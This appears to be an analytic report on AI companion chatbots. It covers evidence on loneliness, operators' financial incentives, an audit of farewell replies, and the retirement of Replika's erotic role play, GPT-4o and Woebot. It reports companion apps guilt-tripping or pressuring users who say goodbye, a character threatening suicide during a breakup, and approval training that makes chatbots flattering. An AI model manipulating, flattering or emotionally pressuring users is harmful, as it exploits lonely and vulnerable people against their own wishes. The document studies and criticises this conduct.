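The evidence for a benefit is strongest for how people feel shortly after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which participants rated their loneliness before and after an activity. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. It also reduced loneliness more than participants had expected.

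De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to the chatbot still reduced loneliness when participants rated their loneliness only afterwards. They ran this experiment because people who give ratings both before and after the conversation might easily guess what the researchers hope to find. In another experiment, they compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that expressed no empathy and a simple chatbot that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard explained the reduction in loneliness better than the chatbot's skill at conversation did.

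They also followed participants for a week, and the companion kept reducing loneliness. De Freitas adds in his later review that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. The companion may bring relief each day without addressing the cause of the loneliness.

"As good as a person" also needs qualifying, because the person in these experiments was a stranger. That comparison may matter little to someone who can call a sister. It is more relevant to someone who has nobody to call at midnight, though it may even be too strict a test, since the realistic alternative is no conversation at all.

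The advantage of a human was clearer when contact continued. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had new university students text either a randomly chosen fellow student or a supportive chatbot every day. Only texting with the human had a significant effect on loneliness, the technology news site 404 Media reported. De Freitas notes that the paired students had met briefly face to face beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison was not entirely even. But better memory would not remove all of the human's advantage, because a fellow student can introduce someone to other people or become a friend after the study ends.

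Another recent trial, by Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), had a more favourable result. It tested a companion designed to support students' well-being for six weeks. According to a summary by De Freitas, one of the trial's researchers, students with the companion reported better well-being, less loneliness and a closer connection to their university than students who received nothing. Comparing the companion with nothing favours the product, but the closer connection to the university matters because it is a sign of a secure base. It also shows that a companion need not pull people away from those around them, at least when its designers intend otherwise.

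### Three explanations for the same pattern

Heavy companion users are lonelier on average, and there are three main explanations. Companion use may cause loneliness, loneliness may lead people to use companions, or each may increase the other.

#### Companions make people lonely

The usual version of this explanation is displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with friends. A companion that is always available and attentive may also change users' expectations and make ordinary friends seem like hard work. Companions can also appear sad or needy, which De Freitas suggests may lead users to look after them and have less care left for other people. Some apps exploit this urge to care when a user tries to say goodbye.

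Companion use displaces human contact only if the user would otherwise have spent that time with other people rather than, for example, watching television. The Character.AI study is consistent with displacement, but its one question about human contact came too late to show whether companion use or human contact changed first. The 21-day trial found no overall harm to social life, although ten minutes of use a day would displace very little.

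#### Lonely people seek companions

Lonely people are almost certainly more likely than others to download Replika. When De Freitas and colleagues interviewed its chief executive and investors, all of them suggested that people use the app because they are lonely. In a survey of 1,006 student users by Maples and colleagues (2024), 90 percent were lonely, compared with 53 percent in similar groups of students, according to De Freitas. The users had signed up before anyone measured their loneliness, so the app itself may have affected the result, but such a large gap would be hard to explain by that effect alone.

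If this were the whole explanation, taking companions away would not make anyone less lonely and might make things worse by removing a source of relief. In the same survey, 30 people, or 3 percent, reported without prompting that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Their accounts cannot show what would have happened without the app, but they are a reason not to assume that heavy use by lonely people is a problem in itself.

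#### Each feeds the other

The loop begins when loneliness leads someone to a companion. The conversation helps for the evening, so the person returns the next day, and over months the habit replaces efforts that might have produced lasting friendships. This explanation fits the evidence on short-term relief well. Users would need a companion less and less if it cured their loneliness, and they would stop using it if it gave no relief, so relief that wears off by the next day gives them the most reason to return.

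In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year to examine whether turning to AI for companionship leads to loneliness and whether loneliness leads people to turn to AI. 404 Media reported that higher chatbot use went with higher loneliness. Repeated surveys let researchers compare a person's months of heavier use with the same person's months of lighter use, which removes the influence of stable traits such as shyness. Researchers cannot rule out that an event such as a bereavement or a move to a new city increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

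The loop is the most plausible of the three explanations for some heavy users, but no study has demonstrated all of it. Experiments support the claim that companions bring relief, and surveys support the link between loneliness and use. The fear of dependence rests mostly on the step from regular use to fewer human friendships, which has the weakest support.

### Average users and heavy users

Using a chatbot for a few minutes a day over three or four weeks seems to do the average adult little lasting good or harm. A conversation with a companion can relieve loneliness for a while. Talking about personal matters with an AI can make people more willing to turn to one the next time, which might matter over several years even if it is harmless over a month. The trials were too small and too short to rule out modest effects, and their participants were adults, so the results are a poor guide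 to the effects on teenagers.

Heavy users were worse off on average than light users in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the Character.AI study and the year-long survey, although the three studies covered different products and defined use differently. A doctor or a friend could reasonably treat a sudden increase in companion use as a possible sign of trouble, but would not have grounds to tell the person that the companion had caused it, because no experiment has assigned people to heavy use.

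Averages are also a poor measure of what happens to the small number of people who become dependent. OpenAI acknowledges that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated among so few users that its effects may not show in overall trends. If its estimate is right that 0.15 percent of weekly users show heightened attachment, a trial of 981 ordinary adults would include one or two of them, and even severe harm to them would not be visible in the average results.

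### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct way to test whether companions cause loneliness would be to assign different amounts of use at random. Asking volunteers to spend three hours a day with a companion would be hard to justify if researchers suspect that it harms them, but they could ask a large group of heavy users to take part and have a random half cut down to, say, twenty minutes a day for three months while the rest carry on as before. If companions cause loneliness, those who cut down should gradually see more of other people and feel less lonely, but they should see no such improvement if loneliness merely leads people to companions.

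The researchers would have to measure human contact and loneliness every week or two, not just at the end. Early results could be misleading, because people may miss a companion at first and recover later. The early distress would still be worth recording as a possible sign of dependence. Some participants would need clinical support, and people who rely on a companion to cope with suicidal thoughts should probably not take part.

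Cutting down on companion use leaves free time, so a third group could cut down and also get help filling that time, for instance through regular calls with another person. If only this group improved, the lack of human company would be the more important problem. If both groups that cut down improved equally, time with the companion would look more like the cause.

For new users, researchers could offer a free subscription to a random half of the people on a waiting list and follow everyone for a year. Some people offered a subscription would use it little, and some of the others would find another chatbot. But because the offer would be random, a difference between the two halves would still be evidence that the offer caused it. The trial would need thousands of lonely people to detect effects as small as those in the Character.AI study.

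Character.AI created a natural experiment when it shut minors out of open-ended chat, since seventeen-year-olds lost access while users who had just turned eighteen kept it. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so comparing their loneliness and friendships over the following months could reveal a good deal about the chat's effects. Some of the younger users will have lied about their age or moved to another app, and researchers would need the platform's records to know how many. A lack of information from the platform also limited Zhang and colleagues, who could not find out whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation during their study, or whether such changes had affected their participants.

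## How platform operators gain from attachment

The companies that run chatbots hold records that could show what attachment does to their users, and they have a financial stake in the answer. The argument that this gives them a reason to build chatbots that are hard to leave has four premises:

1. A company's revenue rises when users spend more time with its chatbot, remain customers for longer or disclose more about themselves.
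2. Attachment makes users do more of these things.
3. The company can measure attachment and adjust the product to increase it.
4. The adjustment harms users.

If all four hold, a company can make money by harming its users. Showing that any company sets out to do so would take further evidence about its products and its internal decisions.

### What each business model rewards

A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns more by keeping subscribers longer. It earns the same from a subscriber who chats for three hours as from one who chats for three minutes, but it loses all further income from either if they cancel. If a hypothetical app charges $10 a month and 10 percent of its subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber makes 10 monthly payments (1 ÷ 0.10), worth $100. If only 8 percent cancel each month, the average rises to 12.5 payments, worth $125, which is a quarter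 more revenue per subscriber.

Every reply also takes computing power. Suppose this costs the app $2 a month per subscriber, which leaves a profit of $80 on the average subscriber at the higher cancellation rate. If attachment cuts cancellations to 8 percent a month but attached subscribers chat twice as much and cost $4 a month, the company earns $6 a month for 12.5 months, or $75, which is slightly less than before. Under a flat fee, the company therefore gains more from customers who are attached but don't chat much. A student who talks to a companion for five minutes a night and panics when it is offline would be more profitable than a widow who happily talks to hers for two hours a day.

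Most companion apps are free to start using. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) describes how companies reserve some features, such as intimate and sexual conversations, for paying users. This gives companies a reason to make the free conversations emotionally close enough that users want more. Some apps also sell extras such as additional messages, so the time users spend chatting leads directly to revenue.

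Advertisers pay for people's attention and for information about them. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper by Goutbeek (2026) for the European Policy Centre, a think tank, compares chatbots with social media. Facebook's users put up with a worse service because their friends are there. Chatbots have no such network, but Goutbeek argues that emotional attachment can keep users instead. He also cites research showing that people disclose more to an AI that seems empathetic, which makes targeted advertising more valuable. According to Muldoon and Mullally, a 2024 Mozilla Foundation review of eleven companion apps found that over 90 percent sold user data to third parties.

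Investors pay for growth, sometimes years before it produces any profit. When Character.AI announced a funding round in 2023, it also reported that its active users spent up to two hours a day on the service. OpenAI has given investors a forecast that depends on 2.75 billion people using its products every week by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company with a forecast like this gains from bringing people back each week, even briefly.

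Attachment seems to bring some people back. Goutbeek cites a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which a relationship-oriented AI increased attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent AI use wanted it more, with no measurable gain in well-being. But De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that companion apps have very long sessions but lose users at a high rate in the long run. Any financial gain from attachment probably comes from a minority who stay.

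### Advertising in ChatGPT

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements in the United States. They would appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, while more expensive plans would stay free of advertising. The company promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

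The test began on 9 February. By 21 October, OpenAI was offering advertising in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026). In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualised advertising revenue was $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday and may not last. Even at that rate, advertising would bring in less than a tenth of the $35 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026. However, Axios reported that the company forecast $100 billion a year from advertising by 2030.

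Longer conversations do not necessarily bring in more revenue from this kind of advertising. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that most campaigns charge by the click or aim for a result such as a purchase. Someone who talks about a divorce for two hours and clicks on nothing earns OpenAI nothing from such a campaign. OpenAI counts only 20 percent of weekly users as showing "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. A user planning a kitchen renovation is worth far more to an advertiser than one who wants comfort.

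OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of many emotional conversations. Its *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, exclude conversations that show loneliness, grief or "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT". If OpenAI's systems recognise these conversations reliably, the company doesn't gain from advertising in them directly. It can still gain indirectly, because a user who comes back every night for comfort may also ask about running shoes, and that conversation can carry advertisements. Depending on the country and the user's settings, OpenAI may also choose advertisements using information from outside the current conversation. A separate rule would be needed to stop the company using what it learnt in a sensitive conversation to choose advertisements elsewhere.

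EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that OpenAI runs the system that selects advertisements separately from the one that writes answers. This is a sensible protection against ChatGPT recommending a sponsor's product in its answers. It offers little protection against the company making ChatGPT warmer or more flattering so that more people return, since that would not involve the advertising system.

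### What an operator can measure

The rule against advertising to dependent users is evidence that OpenAI tries to detect dependence in individual conversations, as it did when it estimated how many users showed heightened attachment. Even a rough measure would be enough to compare two versions of a product.

De Freitas and colleagues searched past chatbot conversations for 60 common ways of saying goodbye, including abbreviations such as "gtg". Goodbyes appeared in 11.5 percent of conversations on Flourish, a well-being companion, and in 23.2 percent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Among the longest conversations, more than half included one. People close most apps silently, but many of the most engaged chatbot users say goodbye first, and a company can program a response to that moment.

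The premise about measurement is also stronger than the argument needs. A company can randomly split its users between two versions of a chatbot and keep the one that loses fewer subscribers. If that version retains subscribers by making them attached, the company has increased attachment without measuring or discussing it.

### Farewell messages in six apps

De Freitas and colleagues audited how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then send a farewell, such as a remark about logging off. They repeated this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

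The replies were manipulative 59 percent of the time on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish gave no manipulative replies. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31 percent.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics in an online experiment with 1,161 American adults. Participants talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. The table combines the two studies.

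| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary, friendly goodbye | None | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A plea that the companion needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
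| A hint at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| A description of holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Carrying on as if there had been no farewell | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The companion's hint that it had one more thing to say was among the mildest messages, and it worked best because it made people curious. Several of the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to write back. None of them kept people talking by making the conversation more enjoyable.

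De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once more. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent did so politely or otherwise softened their replies. One, whose companion had described grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back after 8 p.m.

Although the effects are proportionally large, even the best tactic kept people only about 80 seconds longer than a friendly goodbye did. However, the participants did not already know Jessie, and the researchers had told them when to say goodbye, so they may have had no pressing reason to leave. In his later review, De Freitas predicts that such tactics will work better on attached users, who would be giving up a source of comfort and abandoning a companion that seems to need them. Nobody has yet tested that prediction.

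These tactics may also lose money. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and that needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. A company that relies on subscriptions has little reason to risk more cancellations for an extra 80 seconds of use, but one that sells advertising or messages might. The audit only partly supports this explanation. PolyBuzz and Talkie showed advertisements and had the highest rates of manipulative farewells, but Chai also showed advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five apps.

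The audit also does not show who made the companions behave this way. The researchers picked from the characters displayed on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users write the characters on Character.AI. A character written as a possessive vampire will probably object when someone leaves, whatever the company wants. Manipulation appeared after only four exchanges, so De Freitas and colleagues reasonably conclude that it is part of the apps' default behaviour. Their stronger claim that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells would need evidence of the companies' instructions or training methods.

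### Companions that resist being left

Months-long relationships can produce pressures that a four-message conversation cannot. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had entered a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Their companions ended almost every message with another question, so conversations had no natural stopping point. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it replied by threatening suicide. The threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

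A user of the app BIMOBIMO said her AI boyfriend would "block" her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages for the day, she said, and she then had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call features like these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. The term describes the BIMOBIMO arguments well but fits the suicide threat less easily, because that came from a user-made character based on a figure in a book who had a mental illness. Character.AI was still responsible for letting the threat through, but may not have designed it.

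The study can't show how common any of this is, since it had only 16 participants, and the researchers found some of them through their public posts about AI relationships. It does show that chatbots outside companion apps can also produce needy replies. When a student in a relationship with ChatGPT complained that he was tired of studying, the reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

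### How training on approval produces flattery

A chatbot can become flattering without anyone at the company intending it. Developers commonly refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the reply they prefer from each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which replies people will like, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Goutbeek points out that people respond well to compliments, agreement and validation, so the training makes these more common.

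Suppose a user writes that her sister has stopped calling. One reply sympathises and blames the sister, while another asks when the user last called her. Many people would prefer the first. A chatbot trained on thousands of such choices will tend to take the user's side, and she may come to find it better company than her sister.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering. The company later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training had probably contributed.

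Flattery could plausibly lead to attachment, but there is less evidence for this step. Lonely users would probably give high ratings to replies that make them feel heard. Training on those ratings could then produce a chatbot that people grow attached to, even if its developers only meant to make it helpful.

Approval is a weaker explanation for the worst farewells, because people found them irritating and would presumably have rated them badly. The model may have imitated clingy lovers in the fiction it was trained on. Or a company may have trained its chatbot to prolong conversations rather than earn good ratings, using message counts that don't distinguish users who stayed out of pleasure from those who stayed out of anger. Laws against manipulative design are hard to apply to such accidental effects if they require proof of intent.

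Whether attachment to a companion harms people depends on what produced it. A companion that remembers a user's exam and asks how it went may increase attachment and do some good. A message that delays someone who wants to leave, without giving them any pleasure, works against their wishes even if the delay is only a minute. The claim that operators' adjustments harm users is convincing for coercive farewells and for arguments that lead to a paywall, but much weaker for warmth in general, because trials have found little lasting harm to average users.

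### Costs that push the other way

Companies can reply that heavy users are expensive. OpenAI earned $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a DeepLearning.AI article. That estimate does not separate the cost of conversations from the cost of developing models, but OpenAI clearly treats messages as a cost, since it offered free users a version without ads if they accepted fewer messages a day (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

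Message limits are good evidence against the charge that companies want people to chat all day for a flat fee. They don't address the charge that companies want people to be unable to cancel, because a company can limit messages and still benefit from attachment. They also don't clear a company that sells extra messages, since it earns more when people chat past the limit.

Harm to users can also be expensive for the company. Goutbeek reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed the first wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI in August 2025, and that at least seven more suits related to suicide were filed by April 2026. A company facing such cases has a strong reason to prevent the worst outcomes. It has less to fear from a user who has stopped seeing friends, since that person is unlikely to sue and may be a satisfied customer.

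Lost trust could matter more in everyday decisions. Axios notes that advertising threatens one of chatbots' main attractions, which is that they seem to work for the user. OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced in a Super Bowl commercial that its chatbot Claude would stay free of advertising. So far, OpenAI's decision to run advertisements appears to have done it little harm. In March it reported that they had not affected its measures of consumer trust, although it chose those measures itself.

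### Testing the claim about time spent

OpenAI states that it does not optimise for time spent. Even if this is true, most of the concern remains, because a company can instead pursue weekly users, renewals or approval ratings, and attachment might increase any of these.

The most useful evidence would be the measures OpenAI consults before it releases a new version, the signals it uses in training, and the targets it sets for managers. A rule that blocked any release that reduced time per user would refute the statement. The statement would be strongly supported if OpenAI had found that a less flattering version brought people back less often and released it anyway. An independent auditor could examine such records without publishing them, and lawsuits may make some of them public.

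Researchers can do a weaker test without the company's help. They could repeat the farewell audit every few months on ChatGPT accounts with and without advertisements, and record how often ChatGPT's replies end with a question or encourage the user to see friends. If the replies made conversations harder to leave as advertising revenue grew, OpenAI would need to explain why. A difference between the two kinds of account would be more damaging, but finding none would not clear the company, because it could have changed the model for everyone.

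## What a user loses when the owner controls the system

OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once because it both owns and runs the system. The owner of any closed-source chatbot can change how it behaves, shut it down, keep users' conversations, and refuse outside inspection. These powers cause some of the harm users suffer, but the rest would occur with any companion, whoever owned it.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a person is worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A similar comparison can show which harms come from the company's control: what would change if the same companion ran on a computer in the user's home, where no company could reach it? A man who has stopped seeing his friends because he finds his companion easier to be with would be just as isolated, so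 the company's control is not the cause. But a woman whose companion turned cold overnight after an update would not have gone through that change.

Knox and colleagues describe companions as vulnerable to "product sunsetting", when a company discontinues them. A copy that the user runs at home would not have this problem. They also note that companions lack a natural end point, so a user may feel obliged to look after one for ever, and this would be equally true of a home copy.

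### Changing the companion: Replika

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content on the app. Replika's owner, Luka, tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role play, a feature for subscribers, worldwide and without warning users, although the order covered only Italy. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

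De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Before the update, the forums received about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards, they received 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates is likely to explain the increase. The number of posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

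Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. The forums' moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines. But one distraught person can write several posts. The software also made mistakes. When the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion. The study is good evidence that the change upset an active community, but it can't show how many users became ill, because the researchers had no symptom scores from the same people before and after the change.

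The team also ran experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those told that nothing had changed. The rating for a cold companion fell to 39 if the company also let users return to the old version. Even users who imagined that their companion had only become better at understanding language gave a rating of 21, compared with 14 for no change. A technical improvement could therefore leave some users feeling that they had lost someone, although people may react differently to a real update.

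In March 2023, Luka let users who had joined Replika before February go back to the earlier version of their companions. This probably helped, but they could do so only because the company agreed.

### Ending the companion: GPT-4o

Many users found GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, unusually warm. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days of that month. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 percent did both. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called the loss a huge blow.

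*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Lai's figures suggest it was both. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often exaggerate for an audience, so the figures describe a campaign rather than ChatGPT's users in general. Public posts can also hide distress. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that people who grieve for an artificial companion get little sympathy and may play down their feelings because they expect to be judged.

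OpenAI did not reverse the second withdrawal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice. It explained that newer models now offered more warmth and more ways to customise their tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The petition *Save GPT-4o* objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. This is a fair objection to using the figure as a measure of demand. Even 0.1 percent of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had a few months earlier would be 800,000 people.

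量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters two weeks after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, where about thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes. By October, an older petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. Some users also complained when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, calling the news painful and the replacement inferior, according to Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

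When OpenAI retires a model, it also affects products that other companies have built on it. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to outside developers after February, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access ends on 14 January 2027. Versions that developers have customised with further training follow OpenAI's schedule for the underlying model. A small company that built a companion on GPT-4o will have to move it to another model, even if its users object.

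### Ending a therapy chatbot: Woebot

Woebot, whose replies therapists had written in advance, closed more gently. Its maker emailed users in spring 2025 to say it would retire the app on 30 June. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), users could download their conversation history until that date. The company says that nobody can now create an account or open an old one, and the software directory entry *Woebot* repeats this. An app-store listing by Woebot Labs describes a version for people with an access code from an employer or clinician, which may be why some web pages still present Woebot as available.

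Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, closed its therapy chatbot but kept the company going with a team of nine, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025). She blamed the closure on regulation, arguing that AI was moving faster than the US Food and Drug Administration could regulate it. The agency had given developers no guidance on how to test products built on language models, STAT reported.

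For people who used Woebot as a workbook, it was probably easier to replace than GPT-4o, because other apps can teach the same exercises. People who had grown fond of Woebot's manner had no such substitute. A downloaded chat history lets them reread its messages but not continue the conversation.

### Keeping the conversations

Woebot's maker promised to anonymise its users' account data after 31 July 2025. The promise did not require deletion, so the company could keep a version of what users had told the chatbot after they lost access to it. Anonymising removes names and email addresses, but a detailed account of a divorce in a small town may still identify the people in it.

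A company can also use such records to build its next product. Yesil Science's *AI Chatbots Are Training on Real Therapy Sessions* (2026) reports that online mental health platforms, including Lyra Health, are training chatbots on selected therapy transcripts. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because Yesil Science, a health-technology site, does not explain whose sessions these were, whether the patients agreed, or how much of the material was written by software. Some of the "curated clinician dialogues" it mentions could be role-plays between therapists.

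If the patients were real, their consent matters more than it would for an ordinary record, because deleting a transcript after training does not reverse its effect on the model's parameters. Language models also sometimes reproduce unusual passages from their training data.

A chatbot trained on real sessions with skilled therapists may respond better to a frightened person than one trained on internet forums. Human therapists also keep notes on a patient's troubles, but they normally use them for that patient's own treatment. A platform can turn what a patient says into a product to sell to an employer or insurer, and the patient has no way to tell whether it has done so.

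### Refusing inspection

In September 2025, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was answering some of their emotional or sensitive messages with a different model. 量子位 reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then publicly described the switch as a safety measure. Sending a distressed person to a more cautious model may well be right, but the users objected that the company had replaced the model they had chosen without telling them.

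*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes OpenAI's voluntary measures to tackle unhealthy relationships with chatbots as world-leading but "light on accountability and transparency". Outsiders cannot check the 0.1 percent figure that OpenAI used to justify retiring GPT-4o. Once developers lose access to the model, independent researchers will not be able to repeat experiments on it or test new claims about how it affected people.

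Secrecy also makes the other three powers harder to challenge. A user who suspects that an update has made her companion colder can compare old and new messages, but she can't find out what the company changed or why.

### The dilemma of withdrawing a harmful system

The power to change or end a chatbot also lets its owner stop one that harms people. OpenAI used this power in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it. In November, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, according to 量子位. If the allegations are true, the users most attached to GPT-4o, who had the most to lose when OpenAI removed it, were also the most at risk from it.

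One critic, whom VentureBeat names as Terre, saw the campaign as evidence of the danger, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This is possible, but loyalty alone can't prove it, since people also campaign to save libraries and local pubs. To tell manipulation from ordinary affection, researchers would need to know how users' lives went while they had the model and afterwards.

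In China, rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid companies to induce emotional dependence, and several large operators simultaneously restricted or retired user-created companions. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 posts about these withdrawals on the social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Users exported their histories, rewrote character descriptions and moved their companions to other services. One found that the conversation continued naturally with the old details intact. Another felt that the companion had become a stranger, and a third described the move as losing a lover for a second time.

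The services handled their withdrawals differently. Users reported that Doubao offered no way to export conversations, while Qianwen let them keep a backup. Yuan and colleagues stress that the rules did not prescribe a single way of withdrawing, so at least some of the loss depended on the companies' choices. The study sampled public discussions for variety and did not survey users, so it can't show how common severe distress was.

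How fast an operator should act depends on the harm. If a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts, it makes little sense to leave it running for its most attached users, since they talk to it most. The operator should expect the shutdown to distress them and arrange for people to help. If the harm is slower, such as a gradual loss of friends, the operator can close the chatbot to newcomers first and give existing users months to adjust. Luka did roughly this in its March 2023 compromise, which let only earlier users return to the old Replika.

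The explanation for a companion's change or removal also affects how users respond. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who believed their companion was intact but trapped behind a company's restrictions kept trying to rescue it, while those who thought the companion itself had changed tended to grieve. OpenAI cited improved replacements and low use, rather than harm, as its reasons for retiring GPT-4o. That spared users from hearing that a source of comfort had been bad for them, but it also gave them a reason to keep asking for it back.

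A company can avoid much of the dilemma by acting before many people become attached. Lazzaro (2025) reported that the founders of Yara AI, a therapy chatbot launched in 2024, closed it in November 2025 because they decided it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems.

### Keeping a copy at home

Some GPT-4o supporters want OpenAI to publish the model's weights so they can run it themselves. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the March 2025 version, 量子位 reports. The coalition argued that OpenAI's own assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously, but none of those ratings covers emotional dependence.

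As a fallback, the coalition asked for a promise not to delete the model. OpenAI's rival Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists. This prevents a permanent loss, but a lonely person can't talk to a stored model unless someone runs it.

Few users could run GPT-4o at home. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* estimates that it has 200 to 500 billion parameters; OpenAI has not published the number. Even at the lower estimate, with each parameter compressed to half a byte, the model would need about 100 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has perhaps 16. Smaller open-weight models do run on a laptop, but a companion moved to a different model can seem like a stranger, as some Chinese users described. When someone on RedNote recommended rebuilding a companion locally, another user replied that they did not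 have a computer. These obstacles may help explain why a petition for GPT-4o's weights had only 472 signatures by October, about a fiftieth of the number on the petition to keep it in ChatGPT.

#### Nobody to call

Users who can run a copy of the model at home gain continuity and privacy, but no company monitors their conversations. An operator can detect a message about suicide and show a crisis line, and can improve that response for all users the next day. Developers can train a model to respond carefully before they release it, but a user running it at home can remove that training, and nobody else will notice if the training fails.

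Faults are also harder to correct when users have their own copies of a model. If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it could have offered a better version days later but could not have recalled the copies. The users who most enjoyed the flattery would have been the least likely to replace their copies.

Liability is also less clear when people run models themselves. Adam Raine's parents could sue OpenAI because it ran the service their son used. If he had used a modified model on his own computer, they might still have tried to sue its developer, but the developer could have argued that it didn't run the model or know about the changes. A company or charity that ran an open-weight model for others could take on an operator's duties, but its users would then depend on it.

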